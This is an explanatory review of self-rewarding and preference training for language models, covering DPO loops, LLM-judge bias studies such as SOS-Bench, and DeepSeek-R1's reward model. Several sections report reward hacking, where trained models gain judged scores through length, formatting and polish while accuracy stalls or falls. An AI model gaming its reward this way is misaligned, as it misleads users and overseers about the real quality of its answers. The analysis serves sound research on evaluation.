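4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
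5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the updated model writes and grades the next batch.

The judging prompt awards an answer up to five points, which are added together. The first three are for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, and answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth is for a clear, well-organized answer in the voice of an AI assistant, and the fifth is for an engaging, insightful answer that shows expert knowledge. No point depends directly on whether the answer is true. The prompt also tells the model to draw on web search, though the model can't search the web.

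The only outside check on the loop was Anthropic's Claude 2, which compared successive checkpoints on 253 validation prompts during each DPO run to decide when to stop training.

### Scores by round

| Llama 2 70B | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (raw) | Answer length (characters) | MT-Bench, all | MT-Bench, math, code and reasoning | MT-Bench, other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9.9 | 1,092 | 6.78 | 3.83 | 8.55 |
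| One round | 15.4 | 1,552 | 7.01 | 4.05 | 8.79 |
| Two rounds | 20.4 | 2,552 | 7.25 | 4.17 | 9.10 |

Answers more than doubled in length, and these win rates aren't adjusted for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped. Each round increased the model's advantage over an SFT baseline in their human evaluation, as it did in GPT-4's, but the human evaluation used only 50 instructions, and the authors did the annotation. They could see which answer was longer, even though they didn't know which model had written each answer.

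Math and reasoning gained least on the judged tests too. On AlpacaEval 2, Yuan and colleagues found improvement in most categories but not in mathematics and logical reasoning. On MT-Bench, the math, code and reasoning group gained 0.34 points and the rest gained 0.55, although the first group's gain was proportionally larger because it started much lower. The reasoning category alone ended at 4.80, below the 5.30 scored by a model trained only on the 3,200 answers, but this difference could be noise because each category has only ten questions.

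The objectively graded tests show a slow decline that the paper's summary, "roughly similar to the baselines", plays down.

| Test | SFT on answers only | SFT on answers and grading | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.5 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.0 | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 85.2 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
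| SIQA (social situations) | 51.5 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 49.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 82.6 | 82.9 | 81.9 | 80.8 |
| GSM8K (math) | 50.7 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 69.8 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |
| OBQA (elementary science) | 57.8 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 58.4 |
| Natural Questions (trivia) | 34.4 | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

Seven of the nine scores fell from the model that the loop started with to the final model, and all seven fell in both rounds. Chance could explain any one of these changes but hardly the whole pattern. The final model looks fine compared with the model trained on answers only, and is seven points better at GSM8K, but the loop started with the model in the next column.

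It is less clear how much ability the model lost. On ARC, HellaSwag, SIQA, PIQA and OBQA, the model's answer is whichever option it assigns the highest probability, and Yuan and colleagues warn that this is far from what their training optimizes. The model does write its answers on GSM8K and Natural Questions, where its scores fell by 2.6 and 3.6 points. But Natural Questions requires an exact match with a short answer, so a wordier model could lose points there without knowing less.

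### Length and flat accuracy

In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeated the self-rewarding loop on Mistral 7B Instruct and reported win rates with and without length control.

| Mistral 7B Instruct | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Answer length (characters) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 16.1 | 23.5 | 1,549 | 59.7 | 49.4 |
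| One round | 26.1 | 26.7 | 1,916 | 59.8 | 50.0 |
| Two rounds | 27.2 | 24.8 | 2,446 | 59.5 | 50.6 |
| Three rounds | 28.4 | 24.0 | 2,871 | 59.5 | 49.8 |

The raw win rate rose by 12.3 points and the length-controlled (LC) win rate by half a point. After the first round, the raw rate rose while the LC rate fell, so the later gains in the raw rate probably came entirely from longer responses. Neither the MMLU nor the GSM8K score changed by much more than a point at any stage.

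The models were weak judges. On a benchmark of answer pairs with known labels, grades from Mistral 7B Instruct identified the better answer about 60% of the time. Grades from a plain Mistral 7B after SFT did so about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Zhou and colleagues also compared the grades with the same model's implicit reward, which is the log-ratio in the DPO loss. In their runs on plain Mistral 7B, the two signals disagreed on about half of the pairs, as would be expected if they were unrelated.

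To fix this, they trained the two signals to agree, used only pairs on which the signals agreed, and penalized length. Mistral 7B Instruct's LC win rate then rose from 22.1 to 35.0, while its GSM8K accuracy stayed at 49%. Better judgments produced a much larger chat gain at equal length but still did not improve math accuracy.

Length doesn't explain every self-rewarding gain either. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of training on Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the test judge. The length-controlled win rate rose from 8.7% to 19.9%. GSM8K accuracy rose from 53.0% to 55.0%, and scores on science questions, TruthfulQA and coding rose by about one or two points. The increases on these four tests are small enough to be chance, though all four scores went up.

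Unchanged accuracy on objectively graded tasks is weaker evidence than a drop. It counts against a real tradeoff on the tested skill, but it doesn't show whether the chat gain is genuine.

### Why the gains stall

Gains from training a model on its own judgments tend to stop after two or three rounds. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training pairs becoming too similar, because the model's worst answers improve along with its best. Over four rounds, the difference in quality between them, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its original size. Once the model represents the two answers almost identically, DPO's push towards one nearly cancels its push away from the other.

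To keep the preferred and rejected answers from becoming too similar, they took rejected answers from the original SFT model wherever those scored lower, and preferred answers from a temporary copy that had been trained further. After two rounds, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 27.9 and scored 56.3% on GSM8K. Four ordinary rounds gave a win rate of 19.9.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, saw scores fall, whereas a vanishing signal would have produced a plateau. They started from a Llama 3 8B model already trained with DPO. When they prompted the model to grade its own answers, its length-controlled (LC) win rate went from 18.2 to 20.3, 21.8 and then 16.9 over three rounds. Their own method, which ranks answers by the implicit reward, reached 27.6 after two rounds and dropped to 20.6 in the third. They suspect that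 reusing the same prompts every round caused the decline. The implicit reward also strongly favored longer answers. On a similar 7B model, before the researchers added a length penalty, its preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than its rejected ones.

### An outside judge and a real drop

Repeated rounds can also come with a clear loss in math. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained OpenChat 3.5, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, for three rounds. The model didn't judge itself. Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, ranked its answers. To stop them from growing, the later rounds added a length term to the DPO loss:

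$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

Δ<sub>w</sub> and Δ<sub>l</sub> are the same log-ratios as in ordinary DPO, with the previous round's model as the reference, and α is 0.02. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the length term adds 2, so the loss starts at 0.13 instead of 0.69 and the model has little left to learn from the pair. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the loss starts at 2.13, and the initial push is about seven times as strong as when it is longer. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs whose preferred answer isn't the longer one.

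| OpenChat 3.5 | LC win rate | Answer length (characters) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.7 | 1,376 | 72.0 | 63.6 |
| One round | 29.4 | 2,058 | 73.7 | 63.0 |
| Two rounds | 42.1 | 1,938 | 66.4 | 61.4 |
| Three rounds | 50.5 | 2,045 | 65.8 | 61.5 |

The final score put a 7-billion-parameter model level with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. The rounds that added 21 points on that benchmark produced no gain on Arena-Hard, which has mostly technical queries. A model trained with one round of plain DPO on the first round's data scored 22.1 on Arena-Hard, while the model after all three rounds scored 20.7. MT-Bench scores did improve.

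Nearly all of the math loss came in the second round, which replaced ready-made answers from a public dataset with the model's own answers and added a length penalty. The penalty could plausibly shorten the working in a math solution. Liu and colleagues don't give GSM8K scores for the version without the penalty, which would have helped to separate the effects of the two changes.

### Better presentation without new knowledge

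Suppose a model wrongly believes a treaty dates from 1848. It writes four answers, all of which say 1848, and then grades them. The date can't affect the ranking because every answer has it and the judge shares the error. The answer with more background and a cleaner structure wins, and DPO makes the model write more like it but does nothing to correct the model's belief about the date.

This argument doesn't hold when only some of the four answers are wrong and the model can recognize an error that it sometimes makes, because the pairs then carry information about correctness. Self-grading can then make the model more reliable on questions it already sometimes answers correctly. Yuan and colleagues similarly conclude from their category results that the training mainly helps the model use its existing knowledge. The judge improved in their run, but mostly before the self-training loop began.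 Training on grading examples filtered by human rankings raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added three more percentage points.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical account of the loop's success, but for a different reward. In their analysis no judging prompt exists. The reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model already gives it:

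$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Putting this into the solution behind DPO raises each probability to the power 1 + 1/β and then rescales. With β at 1, if a model gives one answer 60% and the only other answer 40%, the first answer's probability rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. The theorem bounds how often the trained model still gives its own most likely answer a probability below a chosen threshold. The bound shrinks with more samples per round, and the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the model's most likely answer keeps some minimum probability and a clear lead throughout.

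"Optimal" in these results means most likely according to the model, so a model satisfies the theorem equally well whether the answer it becomes certain of is right or wrong. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds don't aim at any external preference. This sharpening would raise accuracy on questions where the model's most likely answer is correct and lower it on the others, but it doesn't explain why a judging prompt improves essays.

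### What the training prompts covered

A simpler explanation for the flat accuracy may be that the training didn't target it. Yuan and colleagues point out that Open Assistant prompts contain little reasoning, and they expected scores on other tasks to hold steady or even fall. Zhou and colleagues attribute their flat results to prompts unlike the tests and to a small learning rate. At that rate, 5e-7, SimPO's drop in math scores on Llama 3 had also nearly disappeared.

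One of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons supports this view. They trained plain Mistral 7B on prompts from the same source, with an external reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, as the judge. The LC win rate rose from 10.2 to 15.9, and the GSM8K score fell from 37.2% to 35.1%. Using an outside judge didn't improve math any more than using the model's own grades had, so self-judgment can't be the whole reason for the lack of improvement.

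*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer test because it includes math and code in the training prompts. It trains Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The model writes a rubric for each question, and a small frozen judge, Qwen3-1.7B, scores the answers against it. Training also improves the rubrics by rewarding those that help the judge tell the model's newer answers from its older ones. The resulting model scored 86.2% on the coding test HumanEval+, compared with 73.7% for a run that used the same model's untrained rubrics. On MBPP+, another coding test, it scored 68.5%, compared with 58.4%. Its AlpacaEval chat score was lower, at 42.2 compared with 45.9, and both runs scored about 95% on GSM8K, which left little room for improvement. Feedback that a model generates for itself can therefore greatly affect objectively graded results when the prompts exercise the skill, and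 the chat score need not move in the same direction.

The trained rubrics also show that the information in such feedback comes from the model itself. For one geometry problem, the rubric gave 80% of the marks for finding a maximum area of 144, a number the model had worked out. Grading this way rewards consistency on problems the model can usually solve, but if the number in the rubric is wrong, the judge will mark the right answer down.

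## SOS-Bench and what the judge rewards

Most of the studies so far checked for losses on a few objectively graded tests, usually GSM8K and MMLU. Feuer and colleagues checked many more by combining 19 existing benchmarks that have answer keys into SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style), a collection of 152,380 test items. They used it to compare three versions of Llama 3 8B before and after DPO. Arena-Hard scores rose by 8.1, 22.8 and 4.6 points, while scores on SOS-Bench's world knowledge section fell by 1.0, 1.8 and 1.8.

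"Style Outweighs Substance" also tests LLM judges and concludes that they put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. The loss of knowledge is small but probably real. The conclusion about judges is less certain, because much of the evidence can't distinguish a preference for style from a good overall impression that raises every score.

### What SOS-Bench covers

SOS-Bench has three parts, which stand in for the common goal that an AI assistant should be honest, helpful and harmless.

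| Part | Stands for | Items | Largest benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | Honesty | 22,550 | MMLU-Pro (12,000), BIG-Bench Hard (6,750) |
| Instruction following | Helpfulness | 740 | IFEval (540) |
| Safety | Harmlessness | 129,090 | BBQ (58,500), SaladBench (30,400) |

Safety accounts for 85% of the items. BBQ alone, a test of social bias in question answering, has more than twice as many items as the other two parts combined. The "world knowledge" part tests reasoning as well as knowledge. It includes MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, along with competition math, coding, and BIG-Bench Hard, which consists largely of reasoning problems. A lower score there could therefore mean weaker reasoning rather than forgotten facts.

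One of the safety benchmarks, WMDP, tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems, and wrong answers count as safe. A model that forgot such facts would score as safer, but WMDP contributes only 3% of the safety items, so this can't explain much.

### Before and after DPO

Of the three starting models, one had gone through SFT on Tulu (a mixture of existing datasets), one on Magpie (generated by an existing chat model), and one on UltraChat. Feuer and colleagues compared each with a version that had also gone through DPO on about 60,000 AI-labeled pairs from UltraFeedback.

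| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 (−1.0) | 43.8 → 44.5 (+0.7) | 50.6 → 51.0 (+0.4) | 4.3 → 12.4 (+8.1) |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 (−1.8) | 36.6 → 38.5 (+1.9) | 43.9 → 48.9 (+5.0) | 18.0 → 40.8 (+22.8) |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 (−1.8) | 41.4 → 39.4 (−2.0) | 47.9 → 48.5 (+0.6) | 9.2 → 13.8 (+4.6) |

The 95% confidence interval around each score is ±0.5 points for world knowledge, ±0.3 for safety and about ±3.5 for instruction following. The uncertainty of a difference between two world knowledge scores is about 0.7 points. Both 1.8-point falls are well above that, and the 1.0-point fall also exceeds it, although the two scores' intervals just touch. The changes in instruction following are all well within the interval. Safety clearly improved on Magpie, by 5.0 points, and the other two safety gains are borderline.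 The table has no intervals for Arena-Hard, but Feuer and colleagues put the benchmark's usual margin at up to 4 points. The gains of 8.1 and 22.8 are well above that margin, and the gain of 4.6 is only slightly above it.

Some scores in the UltraChat row also differ from those given elsewhere in the paper for the same comparison. There, the safety score after DPO is 46.8, a loss of 1.1 points. The row's 48.5 may be a copying error, because the other version lists it as the score of a different method, IPO. The Arena-Hard score before DPO is 4.4 there instead of 9.2, which would double the gain to 9.4 points. World knowledge falls by 1.8 points in both versions.

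These intervals account only for the number of test questions, not for variation between training runs. There is one DPO run per starting model. Still, the direction of change on Arena-Hard was the same in all three runs, as was the direction of change on world knowledge.

A fall of 1.8 points amounts to about 400 of the 22,550 questions. This is much smaller than the 21-point loss of math accuracy in the released SimPO run. It accompanied an Arena-Hard gain of 22.8 points on Magpie but a far smaller gain on UltraChat. If a better chat score required some loss of knowledge, the loss per point gained varied a great deal.

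The two kinds of score also diverged before any preference training. With SFT alone, the Magpie model scored 18.0 on Arena-Hard, higher than the Tulu model scored even after DPO. But it scored lower than the Tulu model on all three parts of SOS-Bench.

Feuer and colleagues also compared preference methods on the UltraChat model. R-DPO is a version of DPO that penalizes length.

| Method | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
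|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| R-DPO | 13.6 | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 |

The three methods with the highest Arena-Hard scores have the lowest scores on world knowledge and instruction following. That looks like a tradeoff, although the differences among those three are too small to rank them. ORPO, the exception, gained seven points on Arena-Hard without losing world knowledge, but it lost almost five points on safety. No method matched or beat the starting model on every measure.

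### How far the loss generalizes

All the DPO runs used UltraFeedback, so the results can't show whether DPO itself or this dataset lowers world knowledge. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the choice of data to matter. They also didn't vary model size, and note that researchers at Anthropic had reported similar losses in 2022, but only in small models. They didn't report a sweep of the learning rate for DPO either, although for SimPO on Llama 3, changing the learning rate reduced a large loss to almost none.

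The closest thing to a replication is by Qu and colleagues, who also trained Llama 3 8B on UltraChat and then on UltraFeedback. They found that DPO raised GSM8K accuracy by about six points. GSM8K isn't part of SOS-Bench, so both results could be right, but if they are, the recipe doesn't lower performance on every objectively graded task.

A measurement artifact is harder to rule out. When Feuer and colleagues changed only the chat template, one Llama 3 8B model's average score on LiveBench, a regularly updated test with known answers, fell from 24.1 to 18.8, about three times the largest loss after DPO. Using the same template before and after DPO should cancel most of this effect, unless DPO makes the model more sensitive to the template.

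### Correlations between benchmarks

The gap between the two kinds of test also appears among finished models. Feuer and colleagues correlated the scores of eight leading models on four public benchmarks. LiveBench and Stanford's HELM suite are mostly graded objectively, while Chatbot Arena uses human votes and Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge.

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
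| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.40 runs from −0.42 to 0.86, which includes the 0.81 correlation between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena. Choosing only top models probably also lowers the correlations, since their scores are close together. These results are too weak to support the claim in the paper's summary that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures.

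Human votes also correlated only weakly with the objectively graded tests. Part of the gap may therefore come from asking which answer is better overall, whether the judge is a person or a model. We also can't tell from a weak correlation across finished models what preference training does to any one of them.

In a more suggestive check, Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's mostly technical questions with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If the judge's scores depended heavily on the models' expertise in each subject, the ranking should have changed more, although a generally strong model could do well on both sets.

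### The judge's scores for style and correctness

Arena-Hard's standard prompt lists qualities for the judge to consider, such as helpfulness and relevance, without specifying how much each should count. Feuer and colleagues rewrote it to require separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then an overall one. They instructed the judge not to mix the criteria or favor longer answers. They defined style as varied wording and a friendly, conversational tone, without long lists or generic introductions, so a judge that followed the prompt would mark down much of what people usually call chatbot style.

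They then correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. The table gives the average for four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges implicitly weight some criteria far more than others. They describe the top-scoring model's answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite, and call this "stylistic reward hacking". The near-zero figure for conciseness suggests that short answers earned little credit.

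The figure for style is weaker evidence than it looks. The judge gives all six verdicts in a single response, and a judge that likes an answer may rate it higher on everything. Psychologists call this a halo effect, which *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) defines as correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what true ability explains. If the judge forms an overall impression first and bases the style score on it, the two will correlate almost perfectly, whatever produced the impression.

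A factor analysis in the same paper also suggests that GPT-4o often didn't distinguish correctness, completeness and style. The analysis looks for a few hidden variables behind 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments, and the largest of them affects the scores for all three criteria about equally. Correctness scores also vary somewhat independently of the other two, so GPT-4o didn't treat the criteria as identical.

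Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested the same five criteria with a partly new panel of judges and found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. When they had the judges score one criterion at a time, the raw scores changed considerably, but the models ranked in the same order. This answers part of the objection, since the ranking doesn't depend on scoring all the criteria in one call. A halo effect is still possible, because the same model reads the same answer each time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges each criterion separately to reduce such effects, though this may not remove them.

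The follow-up also shows how a correlation can reach 0.999. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the five criteria accounted for about 74% of the variation in individual overall verdicts. After Feuer, Tseng and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, as Arena-Hard does to rank models, the criteria accounted for close to 100% of the variation in the ratings. Combining hundreds of verdicts per model hides most of the cases where the overall verdict departs from the criteria. With a version of DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the criteria accounted for as little as a tenth of the variation in individual verdicts. So a judge's stated scores may be a poor guide to why it picked a particular answer.

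### Altered answers

For a more direct test, Feuer and colleagues altered the replies of their top model, the Magpie model after DPO, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. They made one type of change at a time and applied it to every reply. They introduced the factual errors by hand and had GPT-4o mini make the other changes, with instructions to leave the facts alone.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
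|---|---|
| Repetitive wording with a small vocabulary | 8% |
| One salient fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

These losses are relative to the original score, so a model that started at 40 would fall to about 35 if every answer contained a factual error, to 15 if its answers were shortened, and to less than 2 if they were sarcastic.

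The changes behind this striking ordering aren't equally large. In one published example, a user asks for a chatbot that can answer questions from spreadsheets and PDF files, and the original reply is a long plan with dozens of points. The "wrong" version changes one tip near the end to recommend formatting the data inconsistently, while the sarcastic version mocks the user in almost every line. Most people would also mind the sarcasm more, and might well miss the bad tip. Shortening changed more than style too, since the instructions were to remove helpful tips and comments in code. The test does show that this judge gave a small penalty for an error that a user might act on and a much larger one for brevity, despite the instruction not to favor length.

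A fairer test would compare style changes with substance changes that people consider equally serious. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) proposes a similar test for judges of research ideas. The proposed test includes pairs in which the weaker idea is presented more grandly, and measures how often the judge still chooses the stronger one.

GPT-4o mini, the judge, gave lower scores to answers with added citations, even though citations can make an answer look impressive. When Feuer and colleagues added genuine but often irrelevant references to another model's answers, that model's score fell by 49%. References chosen to fit the question and spread through the answer lowered it by 48%. In many cases the judge gave the unnecessary citations as a reason for the lower mark.

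### An invented example

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how a judge with these priorities could raise the score of a model that has become less accurate. Suppose a judge marks style and correctness from 0 to 10 and combines them as

$$S = 0.8 \times \text{style} + 0.2 \times \text{correctness}$$

The baseline's answers get 6 on both, so its total is 6.0. With the totals as rewards, the Bradley–Terry formula gives these win rates.

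| Invented model | Style | Correctness | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 7 | 5.4 | 35% |
| After training | 7 | 5 | 6.6 | 65% |

The win rate almost doubles as correctness drops by two points. A judge with the opposite weights would give the same answers a win rate of 65% before training and 35% after. With equal weights, the win rate would stay at 50%.

Under the original weights, one extra point of style makes up for four points of correctness. If the same judge labels the training pairs, it will sometimes mark a polished wrong answer as preferred, and training will push the model towards such answers. But correctness could also fall for an unrelated reason, such as forgetting caused by a high learning rate, and the judged score would still go up. A loss of 1.8 points in world knowledge would be even easier to miss.

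### Newer measurements of what judges reward

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared answers with the same content in markdown and in plain prose to isolate the effect of formatting. The table shows how much more often each judge chose the markdown or longer answer than the alternative. A score of 1 means the judge always chose it, −1 means it never did, and 0 means no overall preference. In the length column, the longer answer was a padded version of the shorter one, nearly three times as long.

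| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

People may find markdown easier to read, so Soumik had two annotators compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time. Four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o 53%. The human sample is tiny, but the gap between the annotators and most of the judges is large. Length preferences vary much more between judges, though all five usually chose the complete answer when the shorter one was truncated. The answers in each pair differed only in style, so the results don't show how much accuracy the judges would give up for it.

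Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tried to measure exactly that. They collected about 50,000 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and had 21 judges, most of them recent, choose an overall winner. In separate calls, each judge also said which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, from factual accuracy to humor. The team then fitted a logistic regression for each judge:

$$P(\text{judge chooses A}) = \sigma(b + \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{d})$$

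The vector **d** records the judge's verdict on each attribute as +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if the judge called a tie or changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. The weights **w** show how strongly each attribute predicts the overall choice. In the table, the average size of a weight is 1. The next column shows how often judges gave a consistent verdict on the attribute, and the last column shows how often two judges agreed on it when they had picked different winners.

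| Attribute | Size of weight | Consistent verdict | Agreement between opposed judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness (counts against) | 5.4 | 13% | 92% |
| Final-answer correctness | 3.9 | 35% | 66% |
| Factual accuracy | 1.2 | 40% | 64% |
| Verbosity | 0.8 | 65% | 93% |
| Formatting | 0.4 | 38% | 85% |

On this measure, correctness counts about five times as much as verbosity and nearly ten times as much as formatting, and harmfulness counts most. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. The newer judges may be better, but the methods also differ. Cao and colleagues analyzed individual choices rather than models' total scores, and they asked about each attribute in a separate call. Their weights are rough because many of the attributes overlap and the regression divides the credit between them. The weights also vary by judge. When the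 fit used the same attribute verdicts for every judge, formatting had the largest positive weight for Mistral Small 24B.

The other two columns suggest how the findings could be consistent. The weight applies to what the judge rates as correct, and that rating is often missing or wrong. Judges gave consistent verdicts on verbosity almost twice as often as on final-answer correctness. When two judges picked different winners and each consistently rated one final answer as more correct, they disagreed on which answer that was a third of the time, so at least one judge was wrong in those cases. A judge can therefore give correctness a lot of weight and still reward a polished mistake, because it doesn't detect the mistake and decides on more visible qualities.

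The effect of a preference for longer answers in training depends on the labels. In Nectar, a dataset with AI preference labels, choosing the more verbose answer matches the label 79% of the time. In PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmarks, it matches only 27% of the time. Cao and colleagues caution that how each dataset's pairs were built contributes to the difference. Even so, training on labels like Nectar's would reward a model for writing longer answers, which would lower its score on data like PPE's.

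Telling the judge to put accuracy first should help if the only problem is that the instructions don't specify how to weight the criteria. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tried this with GPT-4.1 as the judge, comparing fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 math and coding prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard. The total score moved by half a point, which is within the noise. The verdict (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 26.9% of the prompts, but it also changed on 21.2% when Yorke reran the original instructions.

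GPT-4.1 may already have put accuracy first, or it may have been unable to apply the instruction. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and comparing two strong models that don't trade accuracy for style is a poor way to test them. The rerun result matters more for training than for benchmarking. Verdicts that change in opposite directions mostly cancel out in a benchmark's total score, but a preference pair keeps its single verdict, and here about one verdict in five would have come out differently on a second try.

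## DeepSeek-R1 and the limit on preference-reward steps

Collecting several verdicts on each pair is one remedy for a judge whose verdicts change on a second try. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this to build a reward model for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the last training stage raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 62.1 to 87.6, while its math and code scores also rose. But the team had seen the reward climb while performance on programming contests fell. They used preference rewards in only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for more steps could lead to what they call reward hacking.

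### Building the reward model

DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, judged pairs of candidate answers to user queries. It used Arena-Hard's judging prompt, which tells the judge to look for mistakes in both answers and consider whether they are helpful, relevant and concise. The five-point scale runs from "significantly better" for one answer to "significantly better" for the other.

DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the two answers in random order. Guo and colleagues averaged the four scores and kept the pair only if the difference was greater than 1. They don't specify the numerical scale, but if "slightly better" counts as 1 and "significantly better" as 2, four verdicts of "slightly better" would not be enough to keep a pair. They also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers comparable across the dataset. The final dataset had 66,000 pairs, all on questions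 that don't require reasoning.

Averaging and filtering remove much of the randomness in the verdicts, but they don't remove a consistent bias. If the judge favors headings, it may choose the answer with headings all four times, and the filter keeps the pair. If the main difference is a factual error that the judge detects only half the time, the scores partly cancel and the filter drops the pair. The filter could therefore increase the share of pairs decided by visible qualities. The length balancing applies only to the dataset as a whole, so longer answers could still win on one kind of question if shorter ones win on another.

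The reward model has the same architecture as R1, plus an output that produces a score. It reads only the final summary shown to the user, not the chain of thought before it. The team limited sequences to 8,192 tokens when training the reward model but set no limit when using it to score R1's answers. It may have scored answers longer than any it was trained on, and those scores would be less reliable. A separate safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, reads both the chain of thought and the summary.

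### How the rewards were combined

R1 starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and its training has four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of examples of readable reasoning produces a model called Dev1.
2. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards turns Dev1 into Dev2.
3. SFT of the base model on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems, produces Dev3. The reasoning examples come from the model trained in the second stage.
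4. A second stage of reinforcement learning turns Dev3 into R1.

Both reinforcement learning stages use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The policy writes 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward *r<sub>i</sub>* with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive *A<sub>i</sub>* more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

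In the second stage, the source of the reward depends on the type of prompt. For a math problem, a program compares the final answer with the key and gives 1 or 0. For a programming problem, it runs the code on test cases. For a general prompt, the helpfulness or safety model supplies the score. On all prompts, the model being trained also gets a small reward for keeping its chain of thought in one language. DeepSeek had already used both rules and reward models to train its previous model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rules wherever possible because they resist exploitation.

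GRPO's formula can magnify small preferences of the reward model. Suppose eight of the 16 answers to a math problem are right and get a reward of 1, while the other eight are wrong and get 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an *A<sub>i</sub>* of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If the reward model instead scores eight answers to an essay prompt 5.00 and the other eight 5.01, the values of *A<sub>i</sub>* are again −1 and 1. The trivial difference in score gets as much weight in the policy update as the difference between right and wrong. When the 16 essays are about equally good, that trivial difference may mostly reflect style.

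The KL penalty does little to limit drift. In the first stage, its coefficient was only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The second stage kept most of these settings. When the reference model is regularly replaced, the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but doesn't tie it to its starting point.

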